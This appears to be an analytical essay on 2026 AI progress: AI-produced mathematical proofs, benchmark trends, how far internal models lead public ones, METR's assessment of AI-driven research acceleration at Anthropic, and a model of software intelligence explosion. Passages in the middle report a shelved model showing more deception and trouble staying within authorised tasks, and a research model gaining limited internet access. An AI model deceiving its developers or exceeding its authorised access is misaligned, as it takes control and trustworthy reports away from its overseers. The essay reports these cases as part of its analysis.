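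*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) breaks down the results. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems tried. Only 21% of the results are counterexamples, in which one example refutes a general statement. There were few known errors. *Mathslopapocalypse* (Grossman, 2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 within a day. Four days after the release, 42% of the results had a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. In November the Xena Project, which promotes Lean among mathematicians, put the share at about 45%.

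The most famous result is a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeta function, whose zeros govern the spacing of the prime numbers. The hypothesis says that these zeros all have a real part of exactly 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously ruled out only a narrowing sliver near a real part of 1. Human experts have since worked through the proof, and one of them called its implications "staggering" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). OpenAI did not use its standard procedure for this proof, so the proof probably took much more than three hours of computation.

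### Counting solved problems

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and finds that mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the top 100 in six months of 2026. That is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four. AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier pace it represents. Since fewer than 32 problems were resolved in those 34 years, resolving 32 at that pace would have taken more than 34 years. Subtracting the half year that passed leaves a jump of at least 33 years, far above the ten-year threshold in AI Impacts' survey of past technologies.

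However, the number of solved problems can jump even when ability rises steadily. Suppose the difficulty of 4,000 problems follows a bell curve, and a model solves every problem up to its own level of ability. If the first model solves 4 problems and each later model is better by the same amount, the next four could solve about 16, 54, 155 and 372. The last model would add about 217 solutions, more than all the earlier models combined.

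The results also depend on one another. One of the October papers shows that no algorithm can decide whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in fractions. The proof relies on two other new results from the same collection, and four further papers cite the result on the zeta function. A single advance can therefore settle several problems on the list.

OpenAI may also simply have tried more problems. In August, it published ten results from an early version of its next model, GPT-6 Astra. In a post on the social network Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get them. The number of results rose 37-fold by October. If the rumour is right, OpenAI tried eight times as many problems, and its success rate rose less than fivefold. But success rates are hard to compare unless the problems are equally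 hard, and Leech and colleagues mention a rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement, which is higher than October's 9%.

The change is less dramatic on a longer and more mixed list, the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The website *Erdős problems in the AI era* shows that the share resolved has risen from 35.5% to 47.2% since its first snapshot.

### The hardest tier of FrontierMath

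Benchmark scores have a threshold too, and here one can work out how sudden a steady climb would look. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, according to The Next Web (2026). On the logistic scale that the Epoch Capabilities Index uses, the distance between the two scores is

$$\ln\frac{0.976}{0.024}-\ln\frac{0.05}{0.95}\approx 6.65$$

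That averages 0.475 units a month over 14 months. Going from 20% to 80% takes 2.77 units, which would take a model family just under six months at that constant pace. A company that released one model every six months could therefore go from failing most of the questions to answering most of them correctly in a single release.

Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* gives a score of 31% for GPT-5.2 Pro, which OpenAI released in December 2025. GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model available by 10 July 2026, scored 83.0%.

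| Model | Months after July 2025 | Score | Score on a steady climb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | 0 | 5% | 5% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 5 | 31% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12 at most | 83.0% | 94% at most |
| GPT-6 Astra | 14 | 97.6% | 97.6% |

The first and last rows agree by construction. GPT-5.2 Pro was close to the steady line. GPT-5.6 Sol may have been somewhat below it, in which case GPT-6 Astra made about four and a half months of progress in roughly two months. This is weak evidence of a jump, because the old version of the tier had only 48 questions. On a test of that length, one more wrong answer would have lowered GPT-6 Astra's score to about 95.5%, a difference of almost a month and a half of progress on this scale.

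Between the first and last scores, Epoch AI also revised the tier, and it now labels the earlier version *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. If the revision removed faulty questions, it raised the scores that good models could reach. For example, if a tenth of the questions had wrong answer keys, a perfect model would have scored only 90%. OpenAI also had access to 28 of the old questions and their solutions, so its models could have memorised them. But GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% of those questions and 50% of the 20 that Epoch AI had kept back, which is the opposite of what memorisation would produce.

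The same release looks like a small step or an enormous one, depending on the benchmark:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain on the logistic scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (computer tasks) | 37.3% | 57.9% | 0.8 |
| Science workflows | 22.4% | 64.6% | 1.8 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83.0% | 97.6% | 2.1 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (abstract reasoning) | 7.8% | 99.9% | 9.4 |

On general ability, GPT-6 Astra was close to the trend. Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models was at about 165.3 when the model came out, and the model scored 166 or 169, depending on the version of the index. It was therefore between three weeks and three months ahead of the trend, which is within the usual scatter. The last row of the table does not mean that GPT-6 Astra was eleven times as far ahead of its predecessor as the first row suggests.

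The October results came from a different model, whose capability is harder to gauge. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes it as "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra" and reports a "step change" in its performance, but OpenAI published no scores alongside these claims. A Tier 4 score would not have been useful anyway, because GPT-6 Astra had already scored near the maximum.

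The earlier results suggest rapid progress more than a single jump. In February 2026, an internal OpenAI model attempted all ten problems of First Proof, a set of research questions on which experts had recently worked (OpenAI, *Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). In May, a model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture about distances between points in the plane (OpenAI (2026) calls it central to its field). In July, the public GPT-5.6 Sol proved the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture, a 50-year-old problem about networks, in one hour. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, other old conjectures were resolved throughout that month. Ten more results followed in August. The October model may well have been ahead of trend, but the evidence available outside OpenAI fits a steep, fairly steady rise in ability that made many open problems solvable by AI within a few months.

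### How soon did rivals produce comparable results?

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in July 2025. By early September 2026, Anthropic and Google had reported their own advances in mathematics, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026).

The most direct comparison concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had asked whether a smooth flow can break down, meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. This question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. On 8 September, OpenAI published a proof that a flow can break down when a smooth outside force acts on it.

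Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had by then spent almost a year on related questions. They used Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and had a breakthrough on 15 August, according to *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, a blog post about OpenAI's announcement (Willison, 2026). Their result was for the Euler equations, which leave out the fluid's viscosity, with an outside force. OpenAI's agents solved the Euler problem without such a force. On 20 November, 73 days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger one.

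On the same day, Alpöge published a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes it as 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people had ever written in that language. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several proof checkers the next day. Anthropic's result came 45 days after OpenAI's weaker version.

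The 45 days between these dates only roughly measure the lag between the models. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the search himself, starting from a simpler mathematical setting, and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Most of OpenAI's October results needed no such guidance, and a model that solves a problem with an expert's help may be weaker than one that solves a similar problem alone. If OpenAI's published proof helped Alpöge, his result also partly reflects copying. Still, a rival that could prove the Riemann hypothesis in November cannot have been very far behind in October.

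This time OpenAI followed a rival. On 1 September it heard a rumour that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved, and it set its agents to work on all the open ones. It had its Navier–Stokes proof 88 hours after launching the first agents. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor the agents saw the rival team's work, but it cannot rule out that data from the team's use of its products helped improve its models. Even without that data, OpenAI had learned from the rumour where a large effort might succeed.

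About 10,000 agents worked at the same time in the group that found the Navier–Stokes proof. Agents wrote 130 billion tokens on that problem, out of 300 billion on all the problems. Willison calculates that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices, which makes $6.5 million for Navier–Stokes. The ten August results took about $2,000 of tokens altogether, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The Navier–Stokes proof is therefore poor evidence of how much better the model was than earlier ones, because no one had spent nearly as much on those. The October collection is better evidence because its average result was cheap, at very roughly $100 to $1,000 by Leech and colleagues' estimate.

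### Why outsiders can see a jump that did not happen inside

A company trains a model, tests it for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, lets its own staff use it (internal deployment), and only then sells it. The best public models therefore lag behind the best internal ones, and the capability available to the public can change suddenly when the delay changes.

Suppose a company's internal models improve by a steady 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and it normally releases each model six months after finishing it. Its best public model is about 7 points behind its best internal one. If it releases the next model after one month instead of six, the public sees five extra months of progress, or 5.8 points. That jump is as large as the one Mythos Preview made on Anthropic's own index, even though the company's internal progress has not sped up.

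Outsiders learn about new capabilities even sooner when a laboratory publishes results from an unreleased model. OpenAI began training the model on 28 August and announced the Navier–Stokes proof eleven days later, while training continued. People compared the proof with what they knew of public models, which had taken months to reach them. Some of their surprise came from seeing a result without the usual delay.

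Withholding a model can make the next public release look like a bigger step than it was inside the laboratory. In September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. The next Astra model to reach the public was GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers got two rounds of improvement at once. This does not put the public frontier ahead of its old schedule, since a release after a long gap may still fall on the existing trend line.

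A pause in training slows progress on a laboratory's best internal models as well. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning. From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. At the usual pace, eleven days of progress adds only 0.4 points, too little to notice on any index. A pause of several months would be visible, and the return to normal progress afterwards could easily be mistaken for a jump.

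### How far ahead are the internal models?

Companies rarely publish scores for unreleased models, so most of the evidence comes from dates. The table converts each delay into index points at 14 points a year, except for GPT-4's, which it converts at the older pace of 6 points a year.

| Internal model | Public model | Delay | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, end of training | GPT-4, March 2023 | 218 days | 3.6 |
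| Claude Mythos Preview, first staff use in February 2026 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 105 days | 4.0 |
| OpenAI's model that disproved the distance conjecture in May 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, which proved a comparable conjecture in July | 51 days | 2.0 |
| OpenAI's October model, start of training in August 2026 | None by 6 October | At least 39 days | At least 1.5 |

The delays start from different events, and the third compares two different mathematical problems, so it's safer to read the table as a range. The gap in these cases is typically about two to four points. Mythos Preview, the only internal model that outsiders could score, was 2.5 to 3.5 points above the best model on sale when Anthropic announced it, which is within that range.

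The gap in what people can do with the models is wider. Very few customers could pay for 10,000 agents to work on one problem for days, even if OpenAI sold them the same model. A company can also give its own staff the computing power it would otherwise use to serve customers.

It is uncertain how much of the October model's advantage extends beyond mathematics. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, objects that OpenAI disclosed neither the model's design nor the procedure. He thinks the system could be a real step towards AGI, or a clever use of Lean and artificial training data in a field where computers can check the answers. OpenAI says that the model did unusually well on its benchmarks in general, "including mathematics". But Mythos Preview was much further ahead of the trend in cybersecurity than in general ability. It would not be surprising if the October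 model were equally uneven, so we can't infer the size of OpenAI's general lead from the 372 problems.

### Release or withhold?

Competition gives companies strong reasons to release a model soon. They earn nothing from customers on an unreleased model, and a rival can release one as good within weeks. In mathematics, the second team to reach a result also misses out on most of the credit. OpenAI went from its first Navier–Stokes prompt to the announcement in one week, and Buckmaster rushed to publish his team's work once he knew about OpenAI's.

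Companies' reasons to hold a model back have become stronger as well. A more capable model can do more harm if criminals misuse it or if it acts against its developers' intentions, as Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra showed. Releasing a model also lets rivals train on its outputs. A model that is good at research is worth more to its owner, which may prefer to use scarce chips for its own experiments.

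In August and September 2025, Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies and universities, 17 of whom expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use, out of the public's sight. So far, however, companies have mostly delayed releasing their best models by months rather than withholding them permanently. Anthropic began selling a model as capable as Mythos Preview 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview, and OpenAI said in October that it was working to release its mathematics model responsibly. GPT-6.1 Astra is an exception, but OpenAI shelved it because of its behaviour, not to keep an advantage.

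Companies can also publish a model's results without releasing the model. OpenAI got the credit for 372 results in October while giving rivals little to copy. It included prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the proofs. Rivals learned that cheap, largely automatic proofs of open problems were possible, which may be enough to redirect their research, but they could not query the model or train on its reasoning. Competition may therefore speed up the announcement of a new ability much more than its release to people outside the company.

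## How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic and OpenAI

Outsiders usually have to guess a company's internal pace from its releases, but from 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic let METR examine evidence from inside the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also thought that help from AI had become the main reason for the faster pace. This doubling is a change in the rate of progress rather than a sudden jump, though rivals could mistake it for a jump if Anthropic held back its models for a while.

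### What METR saw

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR reviewed benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, training computation, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR dated the models that Anthropic never released by the day most employees could first work with them. It did not test those models itself. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR never asked for access to them, and that Anthropic could decline individual requests for data.

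METR controlled the methods and conclusions, but Anthropic controlled which evidence METR could publish. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know what was withheld but cannot check it. METR reports that, even with full access, it found several plausible readings of much of the evidence, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to put it together.

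METR is somewhat independent of the companies it studies. Donations fund it and it takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access to their models (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press).

### How much faster?

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In METR's main analysis, AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. dprkay gives the recent rate as 29 points a year, which implies a rate of about 15 points a year before October 2025.

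| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 |
| Main analysis, 95% interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Range that would not have surprised METR's team | 1.3 to 3 |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or scale. The scale matters a lot because the measured gap between two strong models depends on how task difficulty is assumed to be distributed. If the hardest tasks are all of similar difficulty, a model that starts to solve them has improved less than if their difficulty varies widely. METR found that most of its alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The scores alone are therefore consistent with both a pace slightly above the old one and a pace almost three times as high.

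The choice of starting period also matters, because Anthropic progressed rather slowly for a while before late 2025, which makes its later pace look more impressive. METR's team based its figure of "about twice" partly on the redacted evidence, and its members did not all agree on it.

### One step or a steeper slope?

Anthropic's unreleased models make it harder to argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at the old rate. Mowshowitz concedes that people who look only at public models could reasonably see it that way.

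Suppose progress had been 15 points a year. A single jump of 5.8 points in April 2026, the size of Mythos Preview's jump on Anthropic's own trend, would leave every later model 5.8 points above the old line. If progress instead sped up to 29 points a year from October 2025, models would be about 7 points above the line in April 2026 and about 14 points above it in October 2026. The two accounts differ by about a point in April, too little to detect with error bars as wide as those for Mythos Preview, but by about 8 points six months later. Telling them apart therefore depends on the newest models, some of which Anthropic had not released. When METR added these, the estimated speed-up rose to 1.9, from the figure of about 1.7 that Anthropic had given with an earlier release.

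The two accounts could also both be partly right, as in dprkay's fit of a step followed by a steeper slope. The new slope is 1.63 times the old one, or 1.69 times when dprkay allows ten weeks for the help from Mythos Preview to show up in later models. dprkay suspects the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached twice the old pace only recently.

On dprkay's chart, the Opus models alone rise by 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the larger Mythos models. The two trends can't both last, since the smaller Opus models would soon overtake the Mythos models. dprkay thinks Opus is catching up, perhaps because Anthropic now trains it on the outputs of Mythos. If so, part of the recent pace may be a temporary benefit of having built one very strong model.

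### Why METR ruled out computing power

A company can also improve its models faster by using more computation for training. METR had Anthropic's figures for training computation and was confident that extra computation did not explain the acceleration.

Anthropic has used more computation nearly every year, and the old trend of 15 points already includes the benefit of that growth. Computation could explain a doubled pace only if its growth had also sped up. METR compared the two and found that this had not happened, but Anthropic's figures are secret, so readers can't check the comparison.

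A rough calculation from public information supports METR. Under Ho and colleagues' formula, a tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 9 points on the public index. If AECI points are about the same size, the extra 14 points in a year would need about thirty times as much training computation as under the old trend. A company that started from 2 × 10²⁵ operations would reach 6 × 10²⁶, well above the 10²⁶ that McCandlish gave as a ceiling for most Claude models of 2026.

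METR's conclusion is about the slope. As dprkay points out, we can't infer from it whether Mythos Preview itself took an unusually large amount of computation. A larger model could have produced a step in April even if training computation grew no faster over the whole period.

### Is AI the cause?

METR's team estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. The estimate is subjective, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the matter. If the pace has doubled, then by this estimate AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times its old level.

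One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. Two of the eleven researchers METR quotes gave hiring as a reason, and one of them called it probably the biggest factor. Another preferred an explanation other than AI, but Anthropic redacted it.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous writer's page of running comments on LessWrong, suggests an alternative explanation, that Anthropic may have got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning as OpenAI did, a year later. On this account, the whole industry's acceleration in 2024 was due to OpenAI, which had begun to train reasoning models. Anthropic's models did not start improving faster until late 2025, when their rate of progress also roughly doubled, a change visible even on the public index. Nobody credited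 coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 were too weak.

Scores from other companies fit this explanation quite well. The frontier on Epoch AI's public index did not accelerate a second time in late 2025. In July, scaling01 estimated that OpenAI's models were improving at about the industry's usual pace, even though its researchers also use agents heavily. METR's lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers also fits this explanation. However, public scores may miss recent gains inside OpenAI.

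METR also thinks factors other than AI played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began. It disagrees about what kept the pace high a year later, but most of the evidence for its view on that is redacted. If the cause was a one-time benefit from reinforcement learning, Anthropic's progress should follow a new straight line, whereas if AI is speeding up research, the line should steepen further as AI improves.

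### What a doubled pace implies for researchers

If AI has doubled overall progress, it must have sped up Anthropic's researchers much more than twofold. Ajeya Cotra (2026) estimates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

#### From overall progress to algorithms

The growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of training computation and algorithmic efficiency. Let *c* be the old growth rate of training computation and *a* the old growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. If the total doubles and *c* stays the same, algorithms have to supply the whole difference:

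$$\frac{\text{new } a}{\text{old } a} = \frac{2(c+a)-c}{a} = 2 + \frac{c}{a}$$

Algorithmic progress must be 2.5 times as fast if computation used to contribute half as much as algorithms, and 3 times as fast if the two contributed equally. Cotra considers 2.5 to 3 reasonable, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

#### From algorithms to labour

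Researchers find better algorithms by having ideas and testing them, and the tests need computing power. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally and combines them in a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics:

$$\text{research output} = \sqrt{\text{labour} \times \text{experiment compute}}$$

If AI speeds up only the labour, the labour speedup must be the square of the desired speedup in algorithmic progress. Making progress 2 to 3 times as fast requires labour to be 4 to 9 times as fast.

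#### Harder ideas

A company that works faster runs out of easy ideas sooner. Anthropic used to offset this by hiring more people and buying more computing power. At the new pace, it uses up ideas faster than its staff or computing power can grow, so AI has to help more and more to keep the pace steady. Cotra therefore estimates that AI now speeds up labour by perhaps ten times, but calls the figure very uncertain.

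An example shows how the estimate rises from a range of 4 to 9 to about 10. Suppose that sustaining the old pace would have required research output per idea found to double every year. After three months at 2.5 times that pace, the company has used up four and a half months' more ideas than it would have at the old pace, so it now needs 1.3 times the effort for the same progress. Labour has a weight of only one half in the formula, so it must rise by a factor of 1.3 squared, or about 1.7. Multiplying 2.5² by 1.7 gives between 10 and 11.

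The answer moves a lot when an assumption changes. Each row below changes one thing in the central case, in which algorithmic progress is 2.5 times as fast:

| Assumption | Labour speed-up needed |
|---|---|
| Central case, before ideas get harder | 6.3 |
| AI causes only 80% of the extra progress | 4.8 |
| Overall progress is 1.4 times as fast, not twice | 2.6 |
| Growth in training computation contributed nothing to the old pace | 4 |
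| Labour has a weight of 70% and experiments 30% | 3.7 |
| Labour has a weight of 30% and experiments 70% | 21 |
| Experiment compute is twice what the old trend would give | 3.1 |
| Ideas get harder, after three months at the new pace | 10 to 11 |
| Ideas get harder, after six months at the new pace | 18 |

The last two rows show why it matters when AI began to help. If AI had driven the acceleration since October 2025, it would by now have to be giving researchers an implausibly large amount of help. METR's view that other factors mattered more at first makes Cotra's estimate easier to believe.

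The Cobb-Douglas formula also assumes, perhaps too optimistically, that fast enough researchers can make up for any shortage of computing power. If research output were instead the harmonic mean of labour and experiments, even infinitely fast researchers could only double it, and the factor of 2.5 would be impossible. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a doubling of progress without faster growth in compute already rules out the strictest views of how much compute limits research. This holds only if AI caused the doubling. Davidson still thinks that a shortage of compute could become a serious limit later, which matters for whether the acceleration can sustain itself.

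Ideas could also have become easier to find for a while. Davidson thinks some of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning, which gave researchers new things to improve. In that case Anthropic needed less extra labour than Cotra calculates.

### What does "ten times faster" mean?

Cotra's tenfold speedup means that each researcher gets as much done as if they had ten days for every day that passes. This is a bigger gain than giving each researcher a team of ten, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this "serial labor acceleration". It covers everything a researcher does, including meetings, reading and thinking, so a tool that speeds up only coding cannot get close to a tenfold speedup.

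Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. The close agreement with the calculation, which Cotra points out, is weak support because the calculation can produce anything from under 3 to over 20, and METR itself treats the polls as very loose evidence.

People also tend to report larger gains in speed than in value. In a May survey by METR (2026), participants reported a median 3-fold change in their speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold change in the value of their work. The figures differ partly because AI makes some low-value tasks so quick that people do many more of them.

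Code output is easier to count. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), writing for METR, nevertheless used this figure to calculate a lower bound on the gain in researchers' effective output. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, each of several standard economic models implies that coding agents alone more than doubled that output. Others at METR disagree, and the condition is demanding, because a model that writes twice as many lines for the same job would halve the real increase.

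### OpenAI's evidence

OpenAI published its own measurements on 18 November in *Research acceleration* (2026), which separates research inputs from outputs. The inputs include how much staff use agents, what those agents cost compared with human labour, and how researchers spend their time. For outputs, OpenAI tracks lines of code changed, experiments and an internal version of the ECI. The index is the closest counterpart to METR's main evidence, because more code and experiments need not produce a better model.

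OpenAI researchers' use of agents has grown quickly. dprkay reads an earlier OpenAI chart as showing that a researcher at the 90th percentile doubled their spending on agents between 10 July and 15 August, to $7,500 a day. That is about $1.9 million over 250 working days at public prices, though the computing power probably costs OpenAI much less. By November, the heaviest users had reached $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). Use can't double many more times unless the agents become cheaper.

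OpenAI's researchers are also running more experiments. Fortune (2026) reports that in mid-August, the number of experiments per researcher was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. Several teams had stopped holding office hours for technical problems because agents were solving many of them. People still chose the research priorities and decided which results to follow up.

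Udinmwen reports that agents working without human help could complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded 79% of the time at checking training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a finished model.

If a researcher's work consisted entirely of such tasks, and agents did 46% of them without taking any human time while the researcher did the rest unaided, output would rise by a factor of 1/0.54, or about 1.9. To reach a factor of ten, AI would have to do nine tenths of the work or speed up the remaining tasks as well. Agents do help with tasks they can't finish alone, so 1.9 is too low an estimate of the total benefit. But OpenAI's figures don't suggest that its typical researcher was working ten times as fast.

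### Choosing experiments and inventing methods

Two controlled tests covered harder parts of research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether models can decide which experiments to run. Models and 24 recruited human experts separately designed experiments and drew conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for every participant. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

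If AI chooses experiments 2.3 times as well, Anthropic gets as much from its research chips as it would from having 2.3 times as many. In Cotra's calculation, this reduces the labour speed-up needed in the central case from 6.3 to 2.7. Anthropic would get the full benefit only if it let the model choose the experiments and if the advantage held for large training runs as well as for test tasks.

The results were much weaker on Epoch AI's InnovationEval, where AI agents achieved at most 15% of the gain that a human-made method had delivered. Current models are evidently better at choosing sensible experiments within a given problem than at coming up with a new method.

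These results are compatible with a doubled pace at Anthropic because they measure different stages of the work. Agents can write eight times as much code while people still spend most of their day on other things. They can let a researcher test many more ideas, even though most of the ideas fail and the chips are already in use. They can also be poor at inventing new methods but speed up the many small improvements that follow an invention. OpenAI's progress from o1 to o3, for example, came largely from applying one method on a larger scale. If most algorithmic progress is of that kind, agents that invent little could still double its pace. If it depends mainly on rare new methods, the 15% is a better guide to what happens once the current methods are exhausted.

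So far, METR's evidence fits the first case better. It is mostly evidence of AI helping people do research, with only early signs of AI working more independently in some parts of model training.

### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Whether the factor is two matters under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for dealing with dangerous capabilities, which includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. As Cotra describes the version in force since July 2026, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects overall capabilities to progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI, not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

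Anthropic wrote in its public Risk Report of August 2026 that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled the pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The private version was less definite. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below a factor of two, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

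METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning. In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, though Cotra thinks it already has.

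METR had been more critical of Anthropic's February report. In a May review, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate. The staff survey was small, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the company had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research well before it could do all the research by itself.

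Part of the current dispute is about the baseline. The policy refers to the *fastest* sustained rate before AI contributed much, whereas METR compared the recent pace with a period that included a slow stretch. If Anthropic's best earlier rate was 17 points a year instead of 15, the factor falls from 1.9 to 1.7. Another difference is that METR's findings apply to well-specified tasks, while the policy is about overall capabilities.

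The condition about causes is ambiguous too. METR estimates that AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its old level, so Anthropic is still below the threshold if AI has to account for the full doubling. But the policy only requires that the acceleration be *plausibly* due to AI, and an estimate of 80% seems enough for that. The policy also covers acceleration that Anthropic expects, so a company that thinks it may imminently reach a factor of two is already close to meeting that condition.

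A measurement with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 cannot show whether Anthropic is above or below the threshold of two. Anthropic therefore has to choose between acting when it may plausibly have crossed the threshold and waiting until it probably has. Waiting has become riskier. METR published its view of the July models 113 days after the date it applied to. At 29 points a year, Anthropic's best internal model would have improved by about 9 points in that time, which is more than the whole jump at Mythos Preview.

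## Whether automated research can keep accelerating by itself

Automating AI research would change the pace of progress much more if each better AI sped up work on the next one, so that the pace kept rising, than if the pace doubled once and stayed there. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) studies this loop in the case where AI systems do all the research on AI software, which covers training methods, data and everything else except the chips. Their discoveries let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, who then make further discoveries. If progress keeps accelerating with no new hardware, Forethought calls this a software intelligence explosion.

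Automated AI research would start with a large workforce. Forethought estimates that the chips needed to train a frontier model can afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and expects that number to reach millions. As a rough figure, it suggests that AI software would then double in quality every month or two instead of every six months. It is less clear whether progress would keep accelerating, because researchers find the easy improvements first and the remaining ones take more work.

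### The condition for acceleration

Let *S* be the quality of AI software, measured by how much research a fixed stock of chips can do, and let *I* be all the research done so far. The usual model connects them by

$$S = c\,I^{\,r}$$

where *c* is a constant. The exponent *r* is called the returns to software research. It is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles. For software to double, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before. But after each doubling the AI researchers also get through twice as much work per day. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed gives

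$$\frac{\text{length of next doubling}}{\text{length of last doubling}} = \frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{\,1/r-1}$$

If *r* is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, because each doubling is shorter than the last, and slows if *r* is below 1, because each is longer. The table compares one case above 1 with one below, both with a first doubling of 30 days.

| Doubling | Software compared with the start | Days if *r* = 0.8 | Days if *r* = 1.2 |
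|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 times | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Second | 4 times | 35.7 | 26.7 |
| Third | 8 times | 42.4 | 23.8 |
| Fourth | 16 times | 50.5 | 21.2 |
| All four | | 158.6 | 101.7 |

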